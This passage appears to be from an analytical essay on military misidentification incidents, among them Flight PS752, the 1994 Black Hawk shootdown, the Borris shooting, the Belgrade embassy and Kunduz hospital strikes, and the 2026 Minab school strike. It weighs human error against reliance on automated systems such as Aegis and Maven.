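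Vincennes also seems to offer some support for relying on tested machines, because the crew misread a height that the machine had measured correctly. One identification rule already in the ship's computers labelled tracks as assumed enemies only above 55,000 feet and 1,150 knots, which no airliner could reach. But Crowe pointed out that Aegis was never meant to recognise types of aircraft. Someone would still have had to decide how the machine should respond to an unidentified aircraft that kept coming. The Navy's standing order was to assume that such an aircraft was an enemy, so a machine following it might also have fired, even with the correct height.

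The Gettysburg case is more direct evidence against the machines. The software lost or delayed the messages that would have identified the jets, and other ships had the same fault. According to Eyer, the missile system checks for a friendly reply before every shot and will not fire if it gets one. Heller might want this kind of automatic safeguard, but that night the reply apparently never reached the missile system.

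Some of the remedies are ordinary. Crowe wanted the large screens to show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, and a senior officer to confirm any report that changed the crew's assessment just before firing. Gettysburg needed a proper handover that included a list of broken equipment. These remedies depend on having someone else to ask, so they are little use to a crew cut off from its headquarters, as Iran said its missile crew was when it shot down Flight PS752 in 2020.

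## Missile crews and pilots who could not identify an aircraft

On 8 January 2020, Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of the country's armed forces, fired two missiles at Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752, killing all 176 people aboard. The missiles came from an SA-15, a Russian-designed vehicle that carries its own radar and missiles. The plane, a Boeing 737-800, had taken off from Imam Khomeini International Airport near Tehran at 6:12 a.m., while it was still dark. Its transponder stopped transmitting about three minutes later, and it hit the ground at 6:18.

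About five hours before it shot down the airliner, Iran had launched ballistic missiles at American forces in Iraq, and its air defences were expecting retaliation. Iran denied the shootdown for three days. Then Brigadier General Amir Ali Hajizadeh, commander of the Revolutionary Guards' aerospace force, said that the air defences had been on alert for cruise missiles and that the operator had mistaken the airliner for one. He said the operator had ten seconds to decide and couldn't reach his superiors.

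Iran's 2021 final report adds that the crew moved the vehicle 100 metres at 4:54 a.m., and that its direction display was off by 105 degrees afterwards. The vehicle then stayed on standby until 6:07. When the airliner appeared, the operator tried to report it to a coordination centre, but the message didn't get through, and he fired without the approval his orders required.

Canada lost dozens of citizens in the crash, and a Canadian government forensic team examined Iran's account. In *Operator Action #1*, a chapter of its findings, the team called the account incomplete because Iran hadn't convincingly explained how or why each error happened. The team had no access to the launcher's recordings, so it could assess whether the account was plausible but often couldn't offer a better one.

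### A display turned by 105 degrees

A radar measures the direction of a contact relative to the vehicle it sits on, so finding the contact's true bearing requires the vehicle's correct heading. If the heading is wrong by 105 degrees, every bearing is wrong by the same angle. The airport was southeast of the launcher, at a bearing of about 135 degrees, so a contact there would appear at about 240 degrees, roughly southwest, towards Iraq. The error also rotates the aircraft's course, so an airliner climbing away to the northwest would seem to be flying east-northeast, towards Tehran.

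The team's experts thought an operator could conceivably introduce an error this large, for example by failing to realign the vehicle after switching it off for transport on a trailer. They were less convinced that a 100-metre move explained the error, because an SA-15 would normally drive that far under its own power and wouldn't need realigning. They also doubted that a unit on high alert would have spent more than an hour on standby.

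### What could have shown an airliner

The false direction did not change the aircraft's height or speed. Flight-tracking data in Defense One's *How Not to Operate a Surface-to-Air Missile Battery* (2020) put the airliner at 7,925 feet and 275 knots when the signal stopped. A typical cruise missile flies low and level at something like 450 to 500 knots. In the same article, David Deptula, a retired American general, recommends the usual checks of transponder, timetable and flight profile. The Canadian team discussed a longer set of checks, mostly in *Operator Action #2*, and what might have defeated each:

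- The radar could measure the climb and the speed. But the team didn't know how precisely this launcher displayed height, so the operator may have had trouble telling a climb from level flight.
- The airliner's transponder worked until the first missile exploded. Russian military equipment, however, may send its queries in a different radio band from the one that civil transponders answer. The team couldn't find out whether this launcher had working IFF at all.
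- SA-15s are known to carry a television camera, which might have picked up the airliner's flashing lights. Background light near the horizon could have interfered.
- Some forces with older equipment mark civil air lanes on the radar screen by hand and verify them with their command.
- A military-run coordination centre had civil radar data and the details of this flight. Iran has not shown whether anyone passed them to the launcher or its immediate command.

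The climb and speed seem the most important, because the operator could see them without help. But the screens on such systems typically show the same icon for every unidentified object, so he would have had to look for the difference. Iran has not explained how he classified the contact, so it is impossible to say whether he misread these figures, ignored them, or had only poor data.

Marked air lanes might have helped the operator notice that his equipment was misaligned. With north wrong by 105 degrees, an airliner on its normal route would have appeared outside its lane and looked more suspicious. But so would every other departure, and several contacts missing the lanes by the same angle would have been a good reason to suspect the equipment.

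### The people above the operator

Nine other flights had left the airport that morning, four of them after the vehicle supposedly moved. If the launcher was misaligned, those flights would also have seemed to come from Iraq. The operator should have reported them, and someone with a wider view should have noticed that his contacts were in the wrong place. In *Command and Control Failures*, the Canadian team concluded that his immediate superiors very likely missed numerous chances to correct him or order him to stand down.

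That conclusion is an inference from Iran's stated procedures, since nobody has published a record of such a conversation. It also assumes that the radar was on. If the launcher was on standby with its radar off until 6:07, Flight 752 may have been the first departure the operator saw after the move. The team had good reasons to doubt the standby claim, but no proof that it was false. Iran's version also reflects badly on the commanders, because it means that a launcher near an international airport became active five minutes before a departure and nobody had noticed that its display was wrong by more than 90 degrees.

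The two accounts also differ on why the link was lost. Hajizadeh suggested jamming or an overloaded system. The Canadian team found no evidence of jamming, and Tehran's military prosecutor also called the jamming theory unsubstantiated. The team thought overload was more likely, either because the network couldn't carry the traffic or because the people at the other end couldn't keep up. The team noted that an outage should have affected other launchers too, but Iran hasn't reported that any were affected.

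The team wrote in *Key Finding 3* that it knew of nothing to contradict Iran's claim that the operator fired without approval. It thought commanders had probably delegated authority further down than usual that night, but that they were very unlikely to have let a launcher's operator fire on his own. However, the team rejected the claim that he was the sole cause.

### Ten seconds and a silent command

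The ten-second figure comes from Hajizadeh, and the operator faced that deadline only if the target was a cruise missile. His uncertainty about how long he had was therefore part of his uncertainty about what the target was, and the contact's speed would have helped him judge both. In ten seconds, a contact at 275 knots covers 1.4 km and one at 480 knots covers about 2.5 km.

According to Iran, its rules required an operator who couldn't identify a contact to ask for approval and hold fire until he received it, so an operator who got no reply was not allowed to fire. This operator seems to have treated his command's silence as a reason to go ahead, much as crews treat an aircraft that doesn't answer IFF. But his commanders had put him in a difficult position. If they told him to expect cruise missiles and gave him a communications link that failed under load, obeying the rule could have meant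 letting a missile through. A second link would have made the rule easier to follow, and the team criticised Iran for not explaining why there wasn't one.

The case partly supports those who would rely on a tested machine. A rule against firing at anything whose flight is consistent with an airliner's would probably have protected Flight 752, because the false north wouldn't have affected how the rule applied. But a program that relied heavily on the direction of approach would have made the same mistake as the operator. In the first days, Defense One raised the possibility that an air defence system had fired by itself, since the SA-15 has an autonomous mode, but the Canadian team later described the launch as a deliberate act.

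### A look that confirmed the mistake

The operator near Tehran sat inside a vehicle and probably never saw the airliner. The American pilots who shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq on 14 April 1994 saw their targets in clear weather, but seeing them made the pilots more confident in a mistaken identification. All 26 people aboard died, including American, British, French and Turkish personnel as well as Kurds.

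The two F-15 pilots were patrolling a no-fly zone that protected Kurdish refugees. An AWACS, an aircraft that uses a large radar to direct others, was controlling both the fighters and the helicopters. Leveson, Allen and Storey, in *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model*, reconstruct what happened after the lead pilot's radar detected something flying low and slow.

He queried it by IFF in two modes. In the first, friendly aircraft in the zone were to answer with code 52, but the helicopters were still sending 42, the code for flights in Turkey. In the second, which every friendly aircraft should have answered, his display showed the right symbol for about a second and then a negative result for four or five more. He twice reported the contact to the AWACS. The first time, a controller told him there was nothing on the radar there. The second time, a controller confirmed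 that he saw something but didn't mention that it might be friendly. The AWACS crew had earlier labelled the helicopters on their screens, but the mountains had since hidden the helicopters and the label had disappeared.

The lead pilot then flew past the helicopters to look at them. He compared what he had seen with silhouettes in a book of aircraft pictures and decided that they were Hinds, a Russian type that Iraq used. He asked his wingman to confirm this, and the wingman answered "tally two". The wingman later testified that he meant only that he could see two helicopters, but the lead pilot took it as confirmation. The lead pilot made one more IFF query in the first mode, got no valid answer, and fired. The wingman shot down the other helicopter.

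The missing reply in the second mode remains unexplained. The official investigation attributed it to the helicopters' use of the wrong code, but a later Air Force analysis found that the fighters should have received the reply whatever code the helicopters were using. The pilots had good reason to trust the system, but after one second of correct information it gave them a faulty result.

The visual check was weaker than it seemed. The Black Hawks carried extra fuel tanks on small wings, which made them look more like Hinds, and none of the training pictures showed those tanks. The Army, which supplied the pictures, had taken them from the ground, while the pilots flew over the helicopters at high speed. In an invented example, pilots making such a pass correctly identify nine out of ten Hinds but also mistake six out of ten Black Hawks with tanks for Hinds. A pilot who thought the two equally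 likely beforehand should put the chance of an enemy at only 60% after identifying a Hind.

The pilot probably assumed from the start that the helicopters were more likely to be hostile than friendly. Almost everyone had told the fighter pilots that there were no friendly helicopters in the zone, and standing orders said that fighters would sweep it before anyone else entered. The helicopters were exempt from those orders because they went there so often, but nobody had told the fighter pilots. Because he had no reason to expect friendly helicopters, a vague resemblance to a Hind was enough for him to identify them as hostile.

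Time pressure is a poor excuse here, because the helicopters were slow and weren't threatening anybody. The rules required the lead pilot to report an unidentified aircraft to a senior officer on the AWACS and wait for approval. Unlike the operator near Tehran, he had a working radio, but he didn't wait or make a second pass. The operation's commander thought the hurry came partly from knowing that other fighters would soon arrive and might get the credit. Much of this account relies on testimony the pilots gave while under investigation for negligent homicide, because the lead pilot had forgotten to turn on his tape.

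Six months before the accident, helicopter pilots had complained that fighters kept locking their radars onto them, and had asked for a way to talk to the fighters. The fighters had new jam-resistant radios, and their procedures didn't include switching to a mode that the helicopters could receive. The Army fitted new radios after the accident.

### Malaysia Airlines Flight 17

The crew that shot down Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over eastern Ukraine on 17 July 2014 is much harder to assess. Their Russian Buk missile killed all 298 people aboard. A Dutch-led investigation traced the launcher to a Russian army brigade, though Russia denies responsibility. In 2022 a Dutch court convicted three men in their absence for their part in deploying the launcher, but none of them was in it. The judges thought the crew had probably meant to hit a Ukrainian military aircraft.

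Flight 17 may be an example of what happens when operators lack information, and people often cite it as one, but investigators haven't publicly established who the crew were, what their screen showed, whether they tried to identify the aircraft, or what they had been told to expect. A Buk launcher can fire using its own radar, but it usually works with a separate search radar and a command vehicle, which give it a wider view of the sky. The known images show a launcher on its own. If it fired without the other vehicles, the crew probably knew less than a full battery would have, though this is only deduced from the equipment. The airliner was flying level at about 33,000 feet on an open air route, which a crew with even a basic picture of air traffic might have recognised.

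### Three F-15s over Kuwait

Three American F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait at about 7 a.m. local time on 2 March 2026, the third day of the war between the United States, Israel and Iran. All six crew members ejected safely. Iran claimed to have shot down the jets, but US Central Command said in *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) that Kuwaiti air defenses had mistakenly fired on them during attacks by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones. It added that Kuwait had acknowledged the incident.

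The term "air defenses" suggests ground-based missiles. Two days later, The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that a Kuwaiti F/A-18 fighter might be responsible. The Journal cited three people familiar with initial reports, and Air & Space Forces Magazine had a similar account from unnamed sources. According to NDTV's *US F-15 Fighters Shot Down By Kuwaiti F-18 That Launched 3 Missiles*, an American official said that one pilot had launched all three missiles. New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) instead reported a general consensus that a Kuwaiti Patriot battery was responsible.

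The fighter now seems the more likely source. Air Data News noted that the visible damage to one F-15, including missing tail fins, fits a missile arriving from behind. A fighter could easily fire from there, though a missile from the ground can also hit an aircraft's tail. Neither Central Command nor Kuwait has publicly confirmed the weapon. In September 2026, *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (Valduga, 2026) reported that US Congressional Research Service figures list the three aircraft as friendly-fire losses, but these figures add little to what Central Command had said on the first day. No inquiry appears to have published findings by December 2026.

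It matters who fired, because the two accounts would support different arguments. If a Patriot shot down the jets, perhaps in automatic mode, the losses would count against relying on machines. If a pilot launched three missiles at three American jets just after sunrise, the questions would be about what he saw and what his commanders had told him. New Lines Magazine seems premature in drawing a lesson about AI from the incident, since it admits that the cause might be software, people or both.

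Nobody has said publicly whether the F-15s were answering IFF queries, or whether the Kuwaitis sent any. A former American fighter pilot quoted by NDTV called the losses perplexing, since sending a query is the first thing a pilot on air defence does. He added that even a switched-off transponder would not justify firing, because flying alone doesn't show hostile intent. When an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado in 2003, there were failures on both sides. The Tornado's transponder failed to identify it, and the battery's crew lacked training and a piece of equipment that might have helped.

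Kuwaiti forces had reason to be nervous, because an Iranian drone had killed six American soldiers at Port Shuaiba the day before. CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike* reports that the Army found the drone went undetected, so the soldiers did not die because someone hesitated too long over an unidentified contact. Their deaths could still have made the next crew quicker to fire.

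### Forty-three shots at Borris

Drones have made the problem more common, because soldiers who have never worked in air defence now have to decide what a light in the sky is. On the evening of 28 September 2025, Danish soldiers guarding Ukrainian trainees at Borris, a training area in Jutland, fired 43 rifle shots at something they took for a drone. Unidentified drones had reportedly closed Copenhagen's airport six days earlier.

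Denmark's Defence Command (Forsvarskommandoen) gave its account of the shooting at Borris in June 2026, in *Resume af evaluering af Forsvarets indsats ifm. luftobservationer*. At about 8:05 p.m. someone noticed a flying object, and a flight-tracking site indicated an airliner at 2,800 metres. Ten minutes later, people in several parts of the camp saw an object that witnesses put at 150 to 200 metres. The officer on duty ordered the soldiers to fire, and they fired at about 8:20. The command thought it unlikely that they had fired at an aircraft, because no relevant aircraft was over Borris at that time.

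That reasoning relied on an incorrect time. sUAS News' *‘They just shot at a plane’* (2026) reports that the broadcaster TV 2 found a message a villager had sent at 8:09, saying that soldiers had just shot at a plane over the camp. Flight data showed that a Dash 8, a propeller airliner of the Norwegian company Widerøe, had passed directly overhead between 8:06 and 8:07.

The army revised its account on 1 October 2026. According to B.T.'s *Forsvaret erkender forkert tidslinje i sag om skud ved passagerfly* (2026), the army now puts the shots between 8:06 and 8:08, based on a soldier's video from 8:06 and a phone call at 8:07:57. It had reached the same estimate before its first report in November 2025 but then replaced it with 8:20, and it doesn't explain why in the revised report. Swissinfo's *Las Fuerzas Armadas danesas admiten fallos en un informe* quotes a more cautious statement from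 the army, which says it cannot rule out that the shots were fired as the airliner passed.

The army still says that the soldiers probably fired at one or more drones. The soldiers are certain of it and say they were aiming in a completely different direction from the airliner. Major General Peter Boysen, the head of the army, said they couldn't have hit it because their bullets reach about 1,900 metres and the aircraft never came closer than about 2,700. These figures suggest that the airliner wasn't in danger, but they don't show what the soldiers were aiming at. The airliner's height is also now given as 2,100 metres, instead of the earlier 2,800.

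The new time makes it harder to maintain that the airliner and the drone were separate objects. In the June version, ten minutes passed between the airliner and the drone, and the soldiers watched the drone for about five minutes before firing. If the first sighting was at 8:05, the shots came at most three minutes later. *DR*, MTV Uutiset's Finnish report on a documentary by the Danish broadcaster DR, adds that the documents describe a fixed-wing drone with a propeller and white, green and red lights. The Widerøe aircraft also had propellers and lights in those colours.

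The soldiers' estimate of the height doesn't help much, because an observer who sees only lights at night and assumes the object is a drone will conclude that it is close. A Dash 8 is about 33 metres long, and at 2,700 metres it looks as wide as a two-metre drone at about 165 metres. Witnesses also said that the object filled most or all of a rifle's sight. Neither an airliner so far away nor a small drone would look that large. An ordinary fourfold sight takes in some six to eight degrees, so an object that filled it at 150 to 200 metres would be roughly 20 metres across. Glare or faulty memory may have misled the witnesses. An airliner seems to be the simplest explanation of what they saw, but the direction in which they say they fired counts against it, and nobody has published evidence that could settle the matter.

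Someone at Borris checked the flight-tracking site and got a correct answer, but the shooting still happened, either because a drone really was there or because the people who fired didn't connect the answer with the object in their sights. The Defence Command admits that it had no systematic way of judging whether a sighting was a drone. It received nearly 200 reports in two weeks, and until 29 September it titled even the unverified ones "drone incident". It also had no clear idea how much drone activity over its bases was normal, and the number of reports rose as it sent out more soldiers to look. A soldier who reads many reports titled "drone incident" would naturally overestimate the chance that the next light is a drone.

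### Low aircraft near Beit El

On 28 May 2026, Israeli troops near the settlement of Beit El in the West Bank fired at a civilian aircraft on its way to Ben Gurion Airport. The army admitted that the troops had mistaken it for a drone. Residents had reported several unidentified drones. Arnaout (2026), citing The Times of Israel, gives two possible reasons for the confusion. Controllers had moved the approach routes east, so airliners were passing unusually low over the area, and a police drone may have been flying there at the same time.

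No damage or injuries were reported, and the army opened an investigation. It didn't say what kind of weapon the troops had used. If the explanation is right, the soldiers were misled partly by a change others on their own side had made, and perhaps by their side's drone. Unlike at Borris, the army admitted the misidentification the next day.

### Holding fire over Poland

During a large Russian attack on Ukraine on 20 November 2026, the pilot of a Swedish Gripen fighter under NATO command intercepted what commanders believed was a Russian cruise missile over Poland. The Kyiv Independent's *Swedish Gripen pilot unable to shoot down suspected Russian missile over Poland* reports that he had permission to fire only if he identified the target. He didn't fire because bad weather kept him from identifying it by eye or with the aircraft's cameras.

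This pilot had at least as much reason to suspect an attack as the operator near Tehran. Polish forces were tracking eleven possible threats, Ukraine was sending them data, and the object appeared where and when a missile could be expected. Two missiles and a suspected drone fell on Polish territory that day, so he may well have let a real missile go. Nobody was hurt, but he couldn't have known that in advance.

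Poland wasn't at war, which made it easier to accept that risk. A commander defending a city under attack might set a looser condition and could justify it. But the condition meant the pilot didn't have to guess what the object was or estimate how bad a mistake would be, because his commanders had already decided what should happen if he couldn't identify it.

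## Buildings struck on outdated or wrong intelligence

American forces have hit an embassy, a hospital and a school that they took for something else. In all three cases, somebody on the American side had the correct information or could easily have got it. A strike on a building usually begins with a file that several offices read, sometimes weeks before the launch, whereas the Gripen pilot had to decide in flight, during an attack and in bad weather. If operators misidentify targets mainly because they are rushed and alone, planners should misidentify buildings much less often.

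### An address in Belgrade

On the night of 7 May 1999, during NATO's air war against Yugoslavia, an American B-2 bomber dropped five satellite-guided bombs on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people. The bombs hit where the planners had aimed them. CIA director George Tenet explained the mistake to the House intelligence committee that July.

The CIA had wanted to hit the headquarters of the Federal Directorate for Supply and Procurement, a Yugoslav agency that traded in arms. It had the street address, Bulevar Umetnosti 2, but a guided bomb needs coordinates. An intelligence officer checked three maps, from 1989, 1996 and 1997, but none marked the directorate or the Chinese embassy's current location. The officer therefore estimated the position from the addresses of known buildings on other streets. Soldiers learn this land navigation method to find the approximate position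 of a distant point. In a city, it relies on house numbers lining up between neighbouring streets, which they often don't. The officer's estimate gave the position of the Chinese embassy, about 300 metres from the directorate.

The nomination then went through several checks. Satellite pictures showed no flag or other sign of an embassy. The databases of off-limits sites gave no warning because they still listed the embassy at the address it had left in 1996, although American diplomats had visited the new one. Reviewers at the US European Command and the Joint Staff compared the coordinates on the target sheet with those in a database. The two matched because an analyst had entered the database coordinates from the same nomination, so more reviews of this kind would only have compared the officer's estimate with itself again. Someone who had recently worked in Belgrade could have caught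 the error, but Tenet said that nobody with that knowledge was consulted.

One intelligence officer doubted the target because the officer had reason to think that the directorate was in a different building. The officer raised the question with colleagues, including staff at the military task force in Europe, but no one stopped the strike. Even this officer didn't suspect that the targeted building was an embassy.

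China has never accepted that the bombing was an accident, and in October 1999 *The Observer*, citing unnamed NATO officers, reported that it was deliberate. Tenet was speaking for the CIA, which had made the mistake, so his account isn't neutral, but it is embarrassing enough that it would be an odd thing to invent. The case may be atypical because the CIA did not normally prepare target packages with coordinates, and Tenet said this was the only target it had nominated in the campaign.

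### The hospital in Kunduz

American forces had the correct coordinates for both the hospital in Kunduz, in northern Afghanistan, and the intended target. On 3 October 2015, Afghan forces asked for an attack on a building that Taliban fighters had seized. An American AC-130 gunship had taken off in a hurry, without the usual briefing or the no-strike list, and an onboard fault then stopped it from receiving electronic messages.

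General John Campbell, the American commander in Afghanistan, summarised the military's investigation that November. It found that the crew believed a missile had been fired at them, so they moved several miles further out, where the aiming system was less accurate. When they entered the target's coordinates, the sensor pointed at an open field. They looked nearby for a building that fitted the verbal description from the ground and settled on a large compound a few hundred metres away, which was a trauma hospital run by Médecins Sans Frontières. The American commander on the ground couldn't see the hospital or the intended target.

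The crew and their headquarters then missed two more chances to notice the mistake. When the aircraft moved closer, the system pointed at the correct building, but the crew had already matched the description to the hospital and kept it as their target. About a minute before firing, they sent the target's coordinates to headquarters, where nobody checked them against the no-strike list, which included the hospital's position. Hospital staff reached the Americans by phone about twelve minutes into the attack. Headquarters took another seventeen minutes to realise the mistake, and by then the gunship had stopped firing. By the organisation's count, 42 people died.

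More time would probably have helped in Kunduz. A few minutes should have been enough to compare the target's coordinates with the no-strike list, because the list was correct and somebody had it. In Belgrade, officials had already made the same kind of check and found no match.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a city of about 80,000 people in southern Iran. Frankel (2026), in the Associated Press report *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago*, described it as the deadliest reported strike of the war. According to *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), Bloomberg's account published in the Los Angeles Times, no other American targeting error this century has killed as many children.

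The number of dead is disputed. Iranian state media reported 182 dead, including 168 children and 14 teachers, according to Aydogan (2026). Straight Arrow News reported that Amnesty International's total was 156, including 120 children. A UN fact-finding mission used the same figures, which the Vietnamese newspaper Báo Gia Lai's *623 trẻ em thiệt mạng tại Iran trong các đợt tấn công* attributes to Minab's prosecutor, who published them on 9 April. *Minab sigue de duelo nueve meses después del ataque* (2026), a dispatch by the Spanish agency EFE in ABC Color, divides the 156 into 120 pupils, 26 staff, nine parents and a worker from a nearby clinic. The pupils were 47 girls and 73 boys, although many reports describe a girls' school.

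The total of 156 dead is the best documented, but these sources may all be repeating the prosecutor's count, in which case their agreement adds little. American reports have used other numbers. In June, ABC News' *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report* (2026) gave more than 165 dead and Bloomberg gave nearly 200. In September, Bloomberg gave more than 150, including at least 123 children.

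### An investigation that remains unpublished

Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, which carried out the attack, ordered an investigation in March and appointed an Air Force general from outside his command to lead it. *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike*, another Bloomberg article, published in the Los Angeles Times, reports that the general had submitted his report by June. *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, in The Straits Times, cites Bloomberg's sources, who said in October that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's advisers meant to withhold the report until after the midterm elections in November. On 27 November, ABC Color wrote that the Pentagon was still withholding its conclusions. The Pentagon does not seem to have released the report by the start of December.

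Congress may force the Pentagon to release the report. The House's draft defence bill would require the Pentagon to hand it over within 30 days of completing it, and the Senate's draft also seeks its release. But the Pentagon could delay the House deadline as long as it can decide when the work is complete. It says the investigation is still going on, while officials told Bloomberg that it had been all but complete for months.

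The United States has not formally accepted responsibility. ARY News' *Pentagon initial report holds US military responsible for Iran school attack* (2026) reported in March that the Pentagon had done so, but it misdescribed a New York Times story about preliminary findings. President Trump at first blamed Iran, then said in July that it might never be possible to say what had happened. But according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, weapons analysts identified fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk, which Iran doesn't possess. In testimony to the House in May, Cooper linked the explosion to an American attack. Officials told Bloomberg that some people in the Pentagon had known within hours.

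Nearly everything else about the causes comes from unnamed officials who spoke to Bloomberg, CNN and The New York Times. The main exception is the satellite images, which anyone can buy. The officials' accounts mostly agree, but some of the same people may have talked to more than one outlet. Officials who describe an investigation also have their own reasons for stressing some causes over others.

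### What the pictures showed

In 2013, the school building and an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps base were part of one compound. Straight Arrow News reported that by 2016, images showed a fence between them and a separate entrance to the school. Bloomberg concluded from commercial images that the walls and entrances were finished by 2017. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch, lines where pupils would assemble, and play markings on the ground. A yard like this strongly suggests a school, though the roof alone would have shown little.

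The school building in Minab had once been a naval facility of the Revolutionary Guards, and American intelligence still listed it as one. Reports differ on what the missiles were meant to hit. Several say the Americans were attacking the base next door. Bloomberg's September account says the school site was itself in the system as a Revolutionary Guard facility and became a recommended target for the first day. If so, two missiles hit the building and its grounds because someone had given them its coordinates based on a wrong record, not because they missed the base. Bloomberg's version is more likely, since it explains why investigators have spent so much effort on the school's entry in the database.

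Cummings wrote in 2019 that the Tomahawk already met her standard for fixed, well-mapped targets, except when a person enters the wrong information, which seems to have happened at Minab.

The New York Times reported that targeting officials were using images that hadn't been updated for seven years. If that figure is exact, the images dated from about 2019 and should have shown the school, because the fence had been up for some three years and the yard had been painted. In that case, old images can't be the whole explanation. CNN's sources said that much of the intelligence on the war's first targets, including the data on the base beside the school, was more than ten years old. Perhaps officials had a 2019 image attached to a description from before 2016, and relied on the description to interpret the image. That would be the same error as on the Vincennes, where the crew believed the typed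 label over the measurements. But this is a guess, and the two outlets' sources may have been talking about different parts of the file.

### A remark in the wrong system

In 2019, an analyst reviewing possible targets in Iran noticed that the site had changed and noted this in a digital intelligence tool. The tool was not linked to the official target database, and the note never reached a commander, according to the June article in the Los Angeles Times. The New York Times had earlier reported that an analyst thought the building looked like a school and told one other person.

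Bloomberg's sources describe the remark as a comment on changes to the site, which might mean only that there was a new wall. A note that the building was now a school would have been much harder to ignore. Either way, an analyst with time to look at the evidence saw that the record no longer matched it, which is what critics of hasty targeting ask for. But there was no way to get the observation into the database from which others would choose targets.

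People reviewed the same building several more times over the following years, and none of them updated the database. A reviewer who is only checking that the coordinates still fall on the right roof has no reason to ask who uses the building. Reviewers who start from the existing description may also look for evidence that confirms it, and a walled compound next to a base would do so. If the later reviewers didn't have the remark from 2019, each of them had to find out independently that the building was a school.

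The way the military stores target intelligence made this likely. The official database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and often depends on people entering information by hand. At least two of the systems in which analysts record remarks on images have historically not been connected to it. In 2020 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, described MIDB as having "long-standing deficiencies". The Pentagon is replacing it with a more automated database called MARS, but is years behind schedule. According to the targeting doctrine of April 2026, MIDB is still the authoritative source and also holds the no-strike lists. A planner who compared the target list with the no-strike list would therefore have been comparing two parts of the same database, much as the reviewers did in 1999.

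### Warnings that the records were old

A planner can see how old a record is. CNN reported in July that the Pentagon's target-development platform had built-in alerts for records that needed rechecking. Three people familiar with the decisions said that senior commanders had approved some of the strikes anyway. Two of them said the reason was "expediency" and that this had directly contributed to the attack on the school, as Straight Arrow News relayed. One source told CNN that it was "obviously old info," according to Aydogan.

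If this is right, the commanders who approved the 2026 strike didn't know that the building was a school, but they had been told that nobody had recently checked. Those who approved the Belgrade strike in 1999 had no such warning, because the file looked complete and nothing in it suggested a problem. The 2026 commanders were closer to a captain who knows that a track is unidentified than to one who has received a false identification.

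A warning is less useful, though, when it appears on everything. If much of the opening list rested on information more than ten years old, many of its records presumably carried the same alert. Everyone already knew the database was old, so seeing the alert again and again would not have helped a commander find the few records that had become false. This suggests that an alert should include more than the date. "An analyst reported construction here in 2019" would have been far more useful. Even without that detail, a commander could have postponed strikes on fixed sites that posed no immediate danger, so the repeated alerts don't excuse approving the targets unchecked.

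American doctrine has an optional procedure for this problem, target vetting, in which officials examine the intelligence behind a target, including any new images and any disagreement about what the target is. A former senior intelligence official told Bloomberg that skipping it before the first day of a campaign would be "unthinkable", and Bloomberg reported that Central Command did vet targets before the war. But vetting could have saved the school only if officials had considered the analyst's remark or taken a fresh look at the site.

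### A thousand targets in a day

The United States hit more than 1,000 targets in Iran in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. The officials who described the investigation to Bloomberg said the administration had demanded an overwhelming attack in the last days of February. The Pentagon wanted to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond, and the order left less time to settle the target list. The officials believed the strike resulted from a combination of small decisions, and that haste made the other weaknesses worse.

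Haste is a plausible explanation, but a weaker one than it first seems, because the record had been wrong for about a decade and several people had looked at the site when there was no war and no deadline. A rough calculation also suggests that the necessary check would have fitted into a few days. Ten analysts dividing 1,000 targets among them, and spending five minutes comparing each description with a recent picture, would finish in a little over eight hours. These numbers are invented, and real analysts would need much longer for each building that looked odd. The staff may well have been too busy for this check, but somebody had given their other tasks higher priority.

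Waiting would also have been less dangerous than it is for a ship's captain. A naval headquarters in a fixed building could perhaps have been attacked on the second day, with some loss of surprise. Delay would still have carried some risk, since Bloomberg's sources said the Revolutionary Guards' naval division was high on the list because it could disrupt shipping in the Gulf. How much risk depends on what the planners thought was inside this building, which has not been made public.

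None of the Pentagon's specialists in preventing civilian harm reviewed the site, partly because of Hegseth's cuts. Such reviews had become routine but were not mandatory. Bloomberg reported that it is unclear whether reviewers would have raised questions about the school.

### What Maven did

Maven Smart System, a decision-support system made by Palantir, combines more than 150 kinds of data into one picture. Commanders use it to choose targets and coordinate operations. In the process for attacking Iran, it came between the intelligence records and the later stages of review. The Minab site went into Maven with its old classification, along with many other possible targets.

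Staff used to spend hours preparing a list of proposed targets and assessing how each one served the aims of the operation. Before the attack on Iran, Maven cut much of this work to several minutes, according to people involved in the Pentagon's review. Officials also said that some people at Central Command relied on the system too much and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. It isn't clear why they expected this.

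Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the data or for finding faults in the intelligence, and that nothing showed its software was to blame, according to the September article in the Los Angeles Times. The company has an interest in saying so, but the officials' published claims describe people who trusted Maven to do something that, on Palantir's account, it wasn't meant to do. None describes a malfunction, such as Maven changing the record or moving the coordinates. Two people who know the contracts told Bloomberg that the government is mainly responsible for the quality of the data, but that users often come to understand such tools differently from what the contracts say.

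This is a slightly unusual kind of automation bias. In the standard case, a person accepts a machine's answer despite contrary evidence. Here the staff apparently took the absence of a warning as a sign that the record was sound, although Maven hadn't checked it. Operators can avoid this error if someone tells them what the system checks, and knowing that is the first of Bode and Watts's conditions for control. Gettysburg's watch had the same problem with an IFF set that they didn't know was faulty.

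It is unclear how CNN's story about alerts fits with Bloomberg's about Maven. If both are right, the Pentagon's systems marked old records while some staff were waiting for Maven to do it. Perhaps the people who worked in Maven never saw the alerts. The sources may also have been describing different people, with commanders who overrode the warnings and junior staff who never knew of them. The investigation, if it is ever published, should be able to settle this. The answer matters for blame because the commanders would have taken a known risk, while the staff would have made a mistake about their tools.

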